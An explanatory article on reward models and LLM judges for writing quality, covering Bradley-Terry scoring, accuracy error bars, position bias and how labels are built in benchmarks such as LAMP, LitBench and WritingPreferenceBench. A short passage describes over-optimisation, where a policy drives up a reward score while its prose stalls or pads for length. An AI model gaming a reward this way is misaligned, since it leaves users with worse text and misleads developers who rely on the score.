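# Reward models for writing quality: how they are trained, tested and carried over to new text

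## What is a reward model for writing quality, and how is its accuracy measured?

A reward model for writing quality is a machine-learning model that takes a piece of prose and returns a score, which should be higher for text that human readers would call better written. Developers use the score as feedback to train a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to produce text that scores higher. They can also use it to rank drafts of the same text, or to compare the prose of different systems, without a panel of readers each time.

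The approach is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. This loop can run for thousands or millions of batches, which is far more text than people could read and rate. The reward model is therefore used as a proxy for human readers, and its scores reflect their judgement only as well as it has learned to predict it.

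Some tasks don't need a reward model because a program can check the output. It can compare the result of a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run code against tests. Researchers call such signals verifiable rewards. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) point out in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* that writing has none. Software can count words and find misspellings, but it has no answer key for whether one account of a funeral is better written than another. Readers have to judge that, and Chakrabarty and colleagues add that labelling good and bad prose takes expertise, which makes the labels hard to collect.

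### From preference pairs to scores

The basic unit of evidence is the preference pair, which consists of two texts written for the same instruction and a label showing which is better. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which a model picks the text labeled better.

Several kinds of model can do the picking. A scalar reward model gives each text a single number. It is typically a language model whose text output has given way to one score, as *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes it. To judge a pair, an evaluator runs it on each text separately and compares the two numbers. A generative reward model is a language model that developers have trained to write its verdict out as text, sometimes after a stretch of reasoning. An LLM judge also writes its verdict, but it is a general language model with nothing more than a prompt asking which text is better. Lambert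 treats the last two under one heading. For writing it helps to keep them apart, because much of the dispute is about how far special training improves on a prompt. (Chakrabarty and colleagues also trained models that take in both texts at once and output only a choice.)

Most scalar reward models connect scores to preferences through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. They assumed that every item has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge picks A over B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, and dividing top and bottom by the strength of A gives

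P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If text A scores 2.3 and text B scores 1.3, the gap is 1, and the model predicts that A wins 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%, of comparisons. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 12.3 and 11.3 would also give 73%, since only the difference matters. A single score from such a model is therefore meaningful only relative to another score. Other scalar models, including some that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained, return a grade from 1 to 10, and a one-point gap on that scale does not necessarily correspond to a 73% win rate.

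The formula also assumes that each text has one strength and that disagreement between readers is noise around it, which suits prose poorly. If half of all readers love ornate writing and the other half hate it, an ornate text and a plain one will get nearly equal strengths, just like two texts that nobody could tell apart.

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that when readers must choose between two texts, their labels cannot show how often they saw no difference. If 60% of readers pick A, it may be that 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B, or that 20% prefer A and the other 80% have no preference and split evenly. Both cases produce the same data, and only a "tie" option separates them.

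### Reading an accuracy figure

Guessing gives a pairwise accuracy of 50%, so the baseline is 50% rather than zero. Pairwise accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the two scores are. A model that scores the better text 5.1 and the worse one 5.0 gets the same credit as one that scores them 9 and 2.

When a judge has to pick the better of two texts, an accuracy far below 50% means that it can distinguish the two kinds of text but consistently picks the kind labelled worse. In the 2025 tests by Chakrabarty and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o, working as an LLM judge, scored 7.5% on Synthetic Mirror, a dataset that pairs paragraphs by acclaimed authors with AI imitations and labels the human originals as better. Random guessing would have scored about 50%. GPT-4o picked the AI imitation in 92.5% of the pairs, so reversing its verdicts would have produced an accuracy of 92.5%.

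An average accuracy near 50% can hide large differences between datasets. A judge that scores 90% on one dataset and 10% on another averages 50%, the same as chance, without having guessed on either. GPT-4o's unweighted mean accuracy was 40.9% on the Writing Quality Benchmark (WQ), a set of five datasets that includes Synthetic Mirror, but its scores on the individual datasets ranged from 7.5% to 56.2%.

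A test set is a sample, so another set of the same kind of pairs would give a somewhat different accuracy, and the difference tends to be larger when the sets are small. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error alongside each score. For items marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of independent items. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the accuracy.

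With 72 pairs and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/72), or 5.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about ±12 points. With 1,959 pairs, the standard error falls to 1.1 points and the interval to about ±2. WQ includes datasets of both sizes. GPT-4o scored 56.2% on the one with 72 pairs (Art or Artifice) and 55.4% on the one with 1,959 (LM Arena). Its interval on Art or Artifice runs from roughly 45% to 68%, so that result is compatible with guessing. On LM Arena the interval runs from 53% to 58%, so GPT-4o has a small but real advantage over chance there.

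The formula is an approximation, and *Position* (2025) warns against relying on it with fewer than a few hundred items. With 72 pairs, it is slightly off when accuracy is near 50% and seriously off when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a model gets all 72 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies no uncertainty, while an exact binomial calculation gives a confidence interval of about 95% to 100%.

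For comparing two models on the same pairs, Miller advises computing the standard error from the item-by-item differences in their results. Models tend to do well on the same items, so some of the sampling error cancels out. If two models each have a standard error of 5.9 points, the difference between them has a standard error of 8.3 points when their results are uncorrelated and 5.9 points when the correlation is 0.5. The calculation requires both models' verdicts on every pair, not just their overall accuracies.

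LLM judges normally generate text by random sampling, which adds a source of variation that scalar models lack. According to *evalci* (2026), two runs of the same model on the same test can differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

### The order of the two texts

An LLM judge reads both texts in a single prompt, and its verdict can change when their order is swapped, which is called position bias. A judge that always picked the first text would score 100% on a test where the better text always came first, and 0% where it always came second.

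If a judge sees each pair of texts in only one order, its preference for a text cannot be separated from its preference for a position. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the judge's log-odds of picking text A equal a quality term plus a position term when A comes first, and the quality term minus the position term when A comes second. Showing the pair in both orders gives two equations, which are enough to solve for the two terms. Suppose a judge picks A 88% of the time when A comes first and 27% of the time when A comes second, which in log-odds is about +2 and −1. Half the sum of these log-odds is the quality term, 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% preference for A. Half the difference is the position term, 1.5, which is three times as large as the quality term.

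Order effects of this size do occur. Zhang and colleagues had three inexpensive models judge pairs of summaries in both orders (apparently 1,000 pairs, the count they give elsewhere for the same data). The order affected the verdict on 142 pairs for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 329 for GPT-4o-mini and 908 for Claude-Haiku-4.5. In 794 of those 908 cases, Claude-Haiku-4.5 chose the summary shown second in both orders. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that reversing the order of 1,120 pairs of answers changed 25.3% of verdicts by Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76.2% of those by the much older Llama3-8B. *LCES* (2025) found a similar problem with student essays. The small model Mistral-7B changed 51.4% of its verdicts on one essay collection, though larger models changed fewer.

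The direction of position bias can vary even for a single model. GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured the second summary in tests by Zhang and colleagues, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it chose the first answer in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. Although 29 questions is a small sample, the contrast rules out correcting every result by the same fixed amount. Most of these judges are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their bias rates should not be assumed to apply to current flagship models. Writing may still be a hard case, because position bias is strongest when the two candidates are close in quality, according to the evidence surveyed in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

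The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the two texts in reverse order the second time, and count contradictory verdicts as a tie. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) traces this procedure to work from 2023. A benchmark can achieve much the same by listing every pair in both orders, since a judge that picks the same position both times gets one item right and one wrong, for half credit. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini picked the same position both times on 78.7% of pairs in one long-form dataset. Even if all its other verdicts were correct, its accuracy over both orders could not exceed 61%.

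Four of the five WQ datasets include each pair in both orders. LM Arena, the largest, includes each pair only once, but the order is balanced across the dataset, so a judge that always picks the same position still scores about 50% on it.

Listing a pair in both orders adds no information about a scalar reward model's accuracy. The model scores each text alone, so it picks the same winner in either order and gets both listings right or both wrong. Miller's treatment of related items counts perfectly correlated items as one observation. Art or Artifice has 144 entries but only 72 distinct pairs, so using 144 in the formula gives a margin of error of ±8 points instead of the correct ±12. Across the whole benchmark, the 4,729 judgements cover 3,344 distinct pairs.

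| WQ dataset | Listed judgements | Distinct pairs | 95% interval at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art or Artifice | 144 | 72 | ±11.5 points |
| Style Mimic | 300 | 150 | ±8.0 points |
| Synthetic Mirror | 1,120 | 560 | ±4.1 points |
| LAMP-test | 1,206 | 603 | ±4.0 points |
| LM Arena | 1,959 | 1,959 | ±2.2 points |

Even these intervals are probably too narrow for some datasets, because the pairs share material. The 72 pairs in Art or Artifice come from only 12 writing prompts, each with four stories that form six pairs. If a model always got all six pairs from a prompt right or all six wrong, there would be only 12 independent observations, and the interval would be ±28 points. The correct interval is somewhere between ±12 and ±28, and calculating it requires the results for each prompt.

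A scalar reward model is immune to position bias but can still have other biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reports that reward models, like LLM judges, tend to favour longer responses. Reversing the order of a pair does not reveal this length bias.

### Familiar pairs, unfamiliar pairs and new text

Accuracy also depends on how the test pairs relate to the training pairs. In the easiest test, developers train a model on part of a dataset and test it on the held-out pairs. Both parts share the same sources, genres and labelling method, so a model can do well by learning patterns peculiar to that dataset. Testing on other datasets is more demanding. Researchers call data out-of-distribution when they differ from the training data in source, genre, length, author or kind of label. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained their models on LAMP, a corpus of AI-written paragraphs with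 professional edits, and tested them on held-out LAMP pairs and on the four other datasets in WQ.

Neither test shows whether a reward model helps anyone produce better text. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N drafts and the reward model keeps the one with the highest score. If the drafts are equally good, it keeps the one it overrates most. Reinforcement learning makes this problem more serious, because each round moves the language model further towards whatever earns a high score, deserved or not. The reward can then keep rising while the writing stalls or gets worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. To test selection directly, Chakrabarty and colleagues had nine professional writers rank a first draft, a random revision and the highest-scoring of twenty revisions. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs cannot replace such a trial, because nobody chose the texts in those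 pairs for their scores.

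## Where do the labels of better and worse writing come from?

A reward model learns to predict the labels in its training data, whatever those labels reflect. If voters on a website favour jokes or long stories, a model trained on their votes will score them higher too, and a test that uses the same kind of votes won't reveal the problem.

The main datasets differ a lot in what makes one text count as better. In some, readers compared the two texts, while in others researchers inferred which was better from how the texts were produced.

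| Dataset | Texts in each pair | What makes one text "better" |
|---|---|---|
| LAMP | An AI paragraph and a professional's edit of it | It is the edited version |
| LAMP-test | Two versions of a paragraph: AI original, AI edit or professional edit | Majority of three writers' rankings |
| Art or Artifice | Two stories from a set of one human and three AI stories | Majority of three experts' rankings |
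| Style Mimic | An acclaimed author's paragraph and a student's imitation | The acclaimed author wrote it |
| Synthetic Mirror | An acclaimed author's paragraph and an AI imitation | The acclaimed author wrote it |
| LM Arena | Two chatbot responses | A user voted for it |
| LitBench | Two stories posted on Reddit | It has more upvotes |
| WritingPreferenceBench | Two AI responses | Trained annotators graded it higher |

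### Edits by professional writers

LAMP stands for "Language model Authored, Manually Polished". To build it, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (*Can AI writing be salvaged?*, 2025) took paragraphs from published writing, 77% of them from fiction in *The New Yorker* and the rest from travel, food, personal and advice columns. GPT-4o turned each paragraph into an open question, such as how an updated dating profile affected a father's success on the app. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B then each answered about a third of the 1,057 questions, in paragraphs averaging 205 words. The published paragraphs were used only to produce the questions, so both texts in a LAMP pair start out as AI writing.

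Eighteen writers with formal training in creative writing then edited the AI paragraphs. They could rewrite or delete any stretch of text, and had to choose what was wrong with it from a list. The list came from a pilot study in which eight writers made about 1,600 edits and described each problem in their own words. The researchers merged the 50 descriptions into seven categories. In the main study, awkward word choice and phrasing accounted for 28% of edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition (spelling out what the reader can already infer) for 18% and cliché for 17%. Purple prose, lack of specific detail and inconsistent tense made up almost all the rest. The writers chose "other" for only 10 of 8,035 edits.

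Three of the writers edited some of the same paragraphs, including one with the phrase "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One writer called it a cliché and shortened it to "The numbers stared back". Another also called it a cliché, but replaced it with numbers "barreling over one another as they raced to some unseemly height". The third called it unnecessary exposition and deleted it. Under LAMP's rule, all three versions count as better than the original. Such pairs give a model consistent evidence against the original phrase but much less consistent evidence about what should replace it.

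Chakrabarty and colleagues chose edits over ordinary preference pairs because two independent responses can differ in dozens of ways. Both may also be bad, in which case a preference between them is little evidence of what makes writing good. An edited paragraph mostly keeps the original's content, so the two versions differ mainly in wording. By an automatic similarity measure, 70% of the edits other than deletions preserved the meaning, although the researchers concede that their cut-off between preserving and changing meaning is fuzzy.

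LAMP's labels are implicit. The edited text counts as better than the original, and no other reader has to agree. In a separate study, twelve of the eighteen writers ranked three versions of a paragraph (the AI original, an AI edit and a professional's edit) without knowing which was which, and nobody ranked a paragraph they had seen before. The professional's edit came first in 65% of the rankings, so it beat the original in at least that share, and probably in more, since an edit in second place can still be ahead of the original. LAMP's rule is therefore right most of the time by these writers' standards. However, they had all worked with the same seven categories, so readers from outside the project might have agreed with the edits less often.

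A few people's taste also carries a lot of weight. Five of the eighteen writers account for 598 of the 1,057 paragraphs, or 57%.

Each writer also scored the paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. From these scores, a model can learn to grade a single text as well as choose between two. The writers used the scale very differently. One gave the AI originals a median of 7 and another a median of 2. To make the scores comparable, Chakrabarty and colleagues subtracted each writer's mean score, divided by that writer's standard deviation, and rescaled the results to 1–10. On the adjusted scale, one paragraph about a driver waiting for a phone call in a storm scored 3.3 before editing and 7.0 after.

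The adjustment corrects for harsh and lenient scorers, but not for people overrating their own work. The "after" score came from the person who had just made the edits, and the researchers intended the scores partly to motivate writers by helping them recognise their own improvements. The ranking study makes the direction of the change fairly credible, but its size (3.7 points in the storm example) is one person's estimate of how much their own edits helped.

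The size of the corpus is also somewhat uncertain. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* reports 1,057 paragraphs, while Chakrabarty and colleagues report 1,282 in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, and their description of the data doesn't explain the extra 225.

### Rankings by experts

In Art or Artifice and LAMP-test, writing experts compared the texts. Art or Artifice uses 12 prompts based on stories in *The New Yorker*. Each prompt has four stories of roughly 1,500 to 2,500 words: the published original and one each by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. Three experts ranked the four stories for each prompt, and in each pair, the story that most of them ranked higher is labeled better.

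Chakrabarty and colleagues state that 25% of the comparisons in Art or Artifice are between a human and an AI story, but the design implies 50%. Each of the 12 prompts yields six pairs, three of which include the human story, so 36 of the 72 pairs compare a human story with an AI one. Missing pairs are unlikely to explain the difference, because the dataset's 144 entries account for all 72 pairs in both orders. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) also reports 144 entries from its own test on the public release. The 25% may be the share of stories that are human, which is one in four.

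The mix of pairs matters because, when the human text is preferred, a model can get a human-AI pair right by recognising AI text, without judging quality. This shortcut could work on half of the pairs in Art or Artifice, twice the stated share.

LAMP-test has a similar discrepancy. It consists of 201 sets of three paragraphs and appears to come from the ranking study described above. Three professional writers ranked each set, and the majority decided which paragraph was better in each pair. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, 33% of the comparisons involve a human-edited text and 66% are between two AI texts. These percentages look swapped, because each set contains an AI original, an AI edit and a professional's edit, so two of its three pairs include a human-edited text.

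When Chakrabarty and colleagues piloted their ranking study with four paragraphs at a time, participants found it hard to rank them, especially to separate second place from third, so the researchers cut the number to three. The experts in Art or Artifice ranked four stories, each several times longer than a LAMP paragraph, so labels comparing the two middle stories in those rankings are probably less reliable than labels comparing the best with the worst.

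Taking a majority also discards information, because a 2–1 split and a unanimous verdict produce the same label. Majority labels can also contradict each other. Suppose one writer ranks three texts A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A scalar reward model has to put the texts in a single order, so it can match at most two of the three labels. Three writers who ranked at random would produce such a cycle in 1 of every 18 sets on average, or about 11 of the 201 in LAMP-test. Real writers agree more than random rankings would, so the number of cycles is probably smaller.

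### Labels inferred from who wrote the text

Style Mimic and Synthetic Mirror have implicit labels, based on who wrote each text. For Style Mimic, 28 students in creative-writing programmes each studied 20 samples by an award-winning author, such as Haruki Murakami or Zadie Smith, and a written description of the author's style. They then tried to recreate one of the author's paragraphs from an instruction describing its content. Each of the dataset's 150 pairs contains an original and an imitation, and the original always counts as better.

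In one Style Mimic pair, Cheryl Strayed and a student each describe a mother dying on St Patrick's Day, and both dwell on how blue her eyes are. Strayed writes of "Daggers of blue wanting and wanting," while the student compares the eyes to a frozen lake. Style Mimic labels Strayed's paragraph as the better one. It may well be, but the label would be the same if it weren't. Some students presumably wrote a paragraph that most readers would prefer, and a model that also prefers it is marked wrong.

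Synthetic Mirror replaces the student with a language model. Chakrabarty and colleagues took 280 paragraphs by acclaimed authors from fiction in *The New Yorker*. A language model extracted the plot and features such as style and length from each paragraph, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote a new paragraph from that description. This gives 560 pairs. The human original is labelled better in every pair, so the labels depend only on whether a person or a model wrote the paragraph.

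Synthetic Mirror is a weak test of literary judgement because the text labelled better is always the one a person wrote. Style Mimic at least avoids this problem, because people wrote both texts.

Chakrabarty and colleagues list the annotators for both datasets as experts in their overview of the Writing Quality Benchmark. An expert wrote at least one text in each pair, but they describe no step in which an expert compares the two. The two datasets supply 1,420 of the benchmark's 4,729 judgements, or 30%. The overall score is a plain average over five datasets, so 40% of it depends on the assumption that the acclaimed author wrote the better paragraph.

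Chakrabarty and colleagues also used reputation to assign scores. LAMP contains no prose that a person wrote from scratch, so its scores offer little guidance on how to grade good human writing. For one experiment, they therefore added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each with a score of 10.0, and 80 paragraphs that students had published in prestigious literary magazines, each with a score of 7.5. They explain 7.5 as a design decision, halfway between an average 5 and a perfect 10. Every added paragraph by an award-winning author thus scores higher than every added student paragraph, regardless of the quality of the individual paragraphs.

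Researchers can apply the idea on a much larger scale when they control how the texts are made. *Evaluating Text Creativity across Diverse Domains* (2025), for example, describes labeling creativity automatically, based on how each response was generated. Such labels take almost no work to produce, but they are only as reliable as the assumption that one generation method produces more creative text than another.

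### Votes by chatbot users

LM Arena is a website where people send a request to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the response they prefer. Chakrabarty and colleagues started with 100,000 samples of creative writing from it. They kept the 7,981 that were in English, had no tie in the vote, and had responses of 100 to 2,000 words. Many of these were not strictly creative writing, so they used GPT-4o to filter them again, which left 1,959 for the benchmark.

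These votes are direct comparisons, unlike the authorship labels, but they don't record why a voter preferred a response, and the reason may not have been the prose. Someone who asks for a wedding toast may vote for the response that gets the couple's story right, or the one that is the right length to read aloud.

Because the benchmark leaves out tied votes, the 1,959 pairs also can't show how often users thought two responses were equally good.

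### Votes by Reddit readers

Fein and colleagues built LitBench from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories responding to a shared prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. The training set contains stories from before 2023, and the test set contains stories from 2023 onwards. Using newer stories for the test makes it less likely that the language models being tested had already seen them.

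Raw upvotes are a poor label because many stories have only a few, and a story posted in the first hour has more time to collect them than one posted the next day. The researchers therefore filtered the stories and pairs in several steps.

1. They removed stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, as well as those shorter than 50 words or longer than 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).
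2. They paired stories written for the same prompt and dropped pairs whose upvotes differed by less than 25% of the higher count.
3. They kept a pair only if the story with more upvotes was posted later. Such a story won despite having had less time to collect votes.
4. They balanced the lengths. After the first three steps, the winning story was the longer one in 65.25% of pairs. The researchers sorted the pairs into 100 groups by difference in length and removed pairs until longer and shorter winners were equally common at each size of difference.

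The result is 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs, and the test stories average 550 words. Many stories appear in more than one pair. The test pairs contain only 3,543 different stories, compared with 4,960 if none were repeated, so the pairs are not fully independent.

Chance can easily produce the 25% margin when stories have few votes. The loser must have at least 10 upvotes, so the winner needs at least 14. If 24 people each flipped a coin to choose between two stories, the split would be 14–10 or more uneven over half the time. Fein and colleagues report that many losing stories are close to the 10-vote minimum. Their winners may have far more than 14 votes, but any pair near both minimums has a very noisy label.

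The rule about posting times is cleverer, but it removes every pair in which the earlier story was better, along with the pairs that an early start decided. It also doesn't remove all effects of timing, because the later story may have been posted at a busier hour.

To test the filtering, Fein and colleagues trained the same small model on two less strictly filtered versions of the data and evaluated it on the LitBench test set. The first, with 395,000 pairs, used the minimum number of upvotes and the margin but ignored posting times. Accuracy levelled off at 65%. The second, with 1.03 million pairs, used posting times and the margin but didn't balance lengths. Accuracy levelled off at 70%, and the model strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. Training on the fully filtered data produced better results than either, with a small fraction of the pairs.

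This is good evidence that the filters change what a model learns, but weaker evidence that they bring the labels closer to literary quality, because the test set went through the same filters as the best training set. A model that prefers longer stories has to do badly on a test set with balanced lengths, though the same preference would help it on unbalanced Reddit pairs. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of each rule, since the larger version apparently dropped both the 10-vote minimum and the length balancing.

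Balancing lengths is still reasonable, because a reward model that has learned to score long stories higher would push a language model towards padding. But if readers prefer longer stories because the characters are better developed, balancing also removes some of that legitimate preference from the data.

### What Reddit votes reward

Fein and colleagues also tried to find out what the remaining labels reflect. They converted each story into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content and style, and subtracted the losing story's numbers from the winner's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that described each of these differences using about four features from a fixed set of 32. A language model read examples of pairs that activated a feature and wrote a short description of it. A linear model then predicted the winner from the features,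 and was correct for 61.2% of pairs it hadn't seen.

Several of the features that predicted a win, such as detailed inner thoughts and emotional self-reflection, are ones a creative-writing teacher might praise. Others seem more like the taste of a particular website. Self-referential storytelling, such as a narrator breaking the fourth wall, had the second-largest positive weight, followed by dialogue with wit, irony or dark humour. First-person narration that stays focused on the narrator's own perspective had the largest weight, and it was negative. Long passages of world-building also counted against a story.

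The researchers conclude that LitBench's preferences capture aspects of writing quality, and not just artefacts of popularity. The linear model's 61.2% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance, shows that the text partly predicts the label. But the model received only features derived from the text, not when a story appeared or who posted it, so its results can't show whether those factors mattered. A taste for jokes about storytelling would also show up as a textual feature, whether or not it was related to quality.

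The researchers read 50 pairs and found that winning stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, while many losing ones felt dry or were hard to follow. Grammatical errors didn't generally distinguish the losers. One prompt asked for a story with a twist ending in 50 words or fewer. In the winning entry, a woman parts velvet curtains, sings, bows to thunderous applause, and then starts washing her hair. It is a good joke, but a model trained on such upvotes might not recognise a good paragraph of quiet realism.

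Fein and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They describe upvotes as an inherently noisy stand-in for quality that may be influenced by social dynamics, humour, the time of posting and the author's reputation. They suggest expert critiques or platforms with more structured feedback as better sources of labels.

### Grades on a rubric

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) designed WritingPreferenceBench to pair texts that were both free of objective errors, so that a model couldn't choose the winner by spotting a factual or grammatical mistake.

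Two creative-writing instructors outlined tasks in 51 categories, from poetry to product manuals, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full prompts. Twenty language models then wrote five responses to each prompt. An automated filter removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear failures to follow the prompt.

Eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, graded the remaining responses. They had eight hours of training, which included 50 practice examples and discussion of their disagreements. A grade of 3 meant creative and fit for publication, 2 meant competent but predictable, 1 meant formulaic, and 0 meant fundamentally flawed or off-topic. Two responses became a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and there was no confounding factor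 such as a large difference in length. This produced 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs.

The rubric doesn't fully separate style from correctness. Its detailed guidelines list writing in the wrong language as a possible reason for a grade of 1, along with rigid templates and awkward vocabulary. The filter should have removed most responses in the wrong language before grading. If it missed some, they are more likely to be in the Chinese pairs, where the losing texts have a median grade of 1, compared with 2 in English. The Chinese pairs may also be easier to judge, because their winning texts have a median grade of 3, which makes the gap between winners and losers wider than in English.

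The claim that the pairs are matched for length is harder to accept. The standard deviation of length is 1,801.9 for winning texts and 593.4 for losing texts in English, and 1,967.5 and 1,311.0 in Chinese. If the pairs were closely matched, the two values for each language would be nearly equal. A winner's length is its loser's length plus the difference between them, so the standard deviation of the winners' lengths can't exceed the standard deviation of the losers' lengths plus that of the differences. The differences must therefore have a standard deviation of at least 1,208.5 in English (1,801.9 − 593.4) and 656.5 in Chinese.

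Ying and colleagues interpret the wider spread in length as a sign of creativity, arguing that mediocre writing converges on a formula while good writing varies in length. That may be partly right, but a few very long winners could also produce much of the spread, which would fit the researchers' description of the distribution as skewed towards long texts. In either case, a reward model could still use length as a cue in at least some pairs.

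The benchmark also has fewer pairs per genre than its description implies. The researchers report at least 20 pairs per category in each language, but the 600 Chinese pairs are spread over 51 categories, an average of fewer than 12 each.

Only four people annotated the English pairs, and at least three of them judged each pair. The two-of-three rule protects against one eccentric grade, but not against a taste that the four share or picked up in training. Together with the one-point minimum, the rule also removes the pairs that the annotators found hardest to separate. LitBench's 25% margin serves a similar purpose. Both benchmarks therefore leave out many of the close comparisons that a reward model must make when choosing among twenty revisions of the same draft.

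## How much do readers agree about which text is better?

Disagreement among readers limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices. If two people often disagree about which text in a pair is better, each label depends partly on who gave it, and a model that predicts 75% of the labels correctly may already be doing as well as possible.

### From agreement to attainable accuracy

Suppose that in every pair, 75% of a large group of readers prefer one text and 25% prefer the other. Without information about individual readers, a model does best by always picking the text that the majority prefers. This model scores 75% against the labels of one randomly chosen reader and 100% against the majority choice of the whole group.

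LAMP-test and Art or Artifice fall between these cases because their labels come from the majority of only three experts. The ideal model would score 84%, which is the chance that at least two of three readers side with the larger group (0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25). With panels of five, it would score 90%.

These figures assume that every pair divides readers to the same degree. The 75% could also be an average over two kinds of pair, with readers unanimous on half of them and evenly split on the rest. A panel's verdict on an evenly split pair is random, so the ideal model would score 75% even against a majority of three. The ceiling for a three-reader panel is therefore between 75% and 84%.

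The 75% is also informative only if the reader is compared with the majority of *other* people. If the reader is one of the three panel members, 75% agreement is expected by chance. Three people flipping coins are unanimous a quarter of the time, and otherwise two of the three are in the majority, so each matches the panel's majority on 1/4 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 75% of pairs.

The choice of label changes the scores of imperfect models too. If readers split 75 to 25 on each pair, a model that picks the group's favourite on 80% of pairs will agree with a single reader on 65% of them (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25).

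### How far professional writers agree

In the LAMP ranking study, three writers ranked each set of three paragraphs, and Chakrabarty and colleagues report a Kendall's W of 0.505. W measures how similar several people's rankings are, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The researchers call this moderate agreement, but three people ranking at random would average 0.33. The average correlation between two judges' rankings is easier to interpret, since random rankings would average 0. For m judges it equals (mW − 1)/(m − 1), which here is (3 × 0.505 − 1)/2, or 0.26. At that correlation, two writers would agree on which paragraph is better in roughly 61% of pairs.

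Nearly all of this agreement seems to be about which type of text is better. The professional's edit had an average rank of about 1.5, the AI edit 2.0 and the unedited original 2.5. If the writers shared these general preferences but their rankings of each set were otherwise unrelated, the published average ranks would produce a W of 0.504, almost exactly the reported value. This assumes that the researchers calculated W for each set and averaged the results. With 200 sets, the writers may have agreed slightly more than this, but there is hardly any sign that they agreed on which particular edits had failed.

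The writers ranked the professional's edit first 65% of the time and the original last 60% of the time. Based on these frequencies, a model that always ranked the professional's edit above the AI edit, and both above the original, would match the majority of three writers on about 79% to 84% of pairs. If the writers agreed on little else, no model tested on these labels could score much above 80%.

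The same project also had three writers independently edit the same 50 paragraphs, then measured how much of the text marked as faulty by one writer was also marked by another. The overlap averaged 0.57, but only 0.23 when a match also required the same reason, such as cliché or purple prose. Some overlap would occur by chance, especially since one writer made 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others about 6. Even so, the writers agreed much more about which text was faulty than about why.

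### Experts and general readers

Larger differences appear between groups of readers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked two groups to compare pairs of excerpts of up to 450 words. One group was 28 readers who had or were working towards a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing, and the other was 516 college-educated general readers. In each pair, an MFA-trained writer and an AI model had imitated the same acclaimed author. Some of the AI excerpts came from prompting GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro, and others came from a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on that author's complete works.

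The study reports agreement as kappa (κ), the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (observed − chance)/(1 − chance). If chance agreement is 50%, a κ of 0.41 means two readers agree on about 71% of pairs. Disagreement between readers also limits how accurately a model can predict a reader's choice. If readers split in the same proportion on every pair, the best possible accuracy is the majority's share, (1 + √κ)/2. If they are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the best possible accuracy falls to (1 + κ)/2.

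| Readers and type of AI text | κ for writing quality | Best accuracy against one reader | Best accuracy against a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained, prompted AI | 0.41 | 71–82% | 71–91% |
| MFA-trained, fine-tuned AI | 0.67 | 84–91% | 84–98% |
| General, prompted AI | 0.08 | 54–64% | 54–71% |
| General, fine-tuned AI | 0.12 | 56–67% | 56–75% |

The accuracies are calculations from the published kappas, and they assume that chance agreement is 50% and that readers judge independently.

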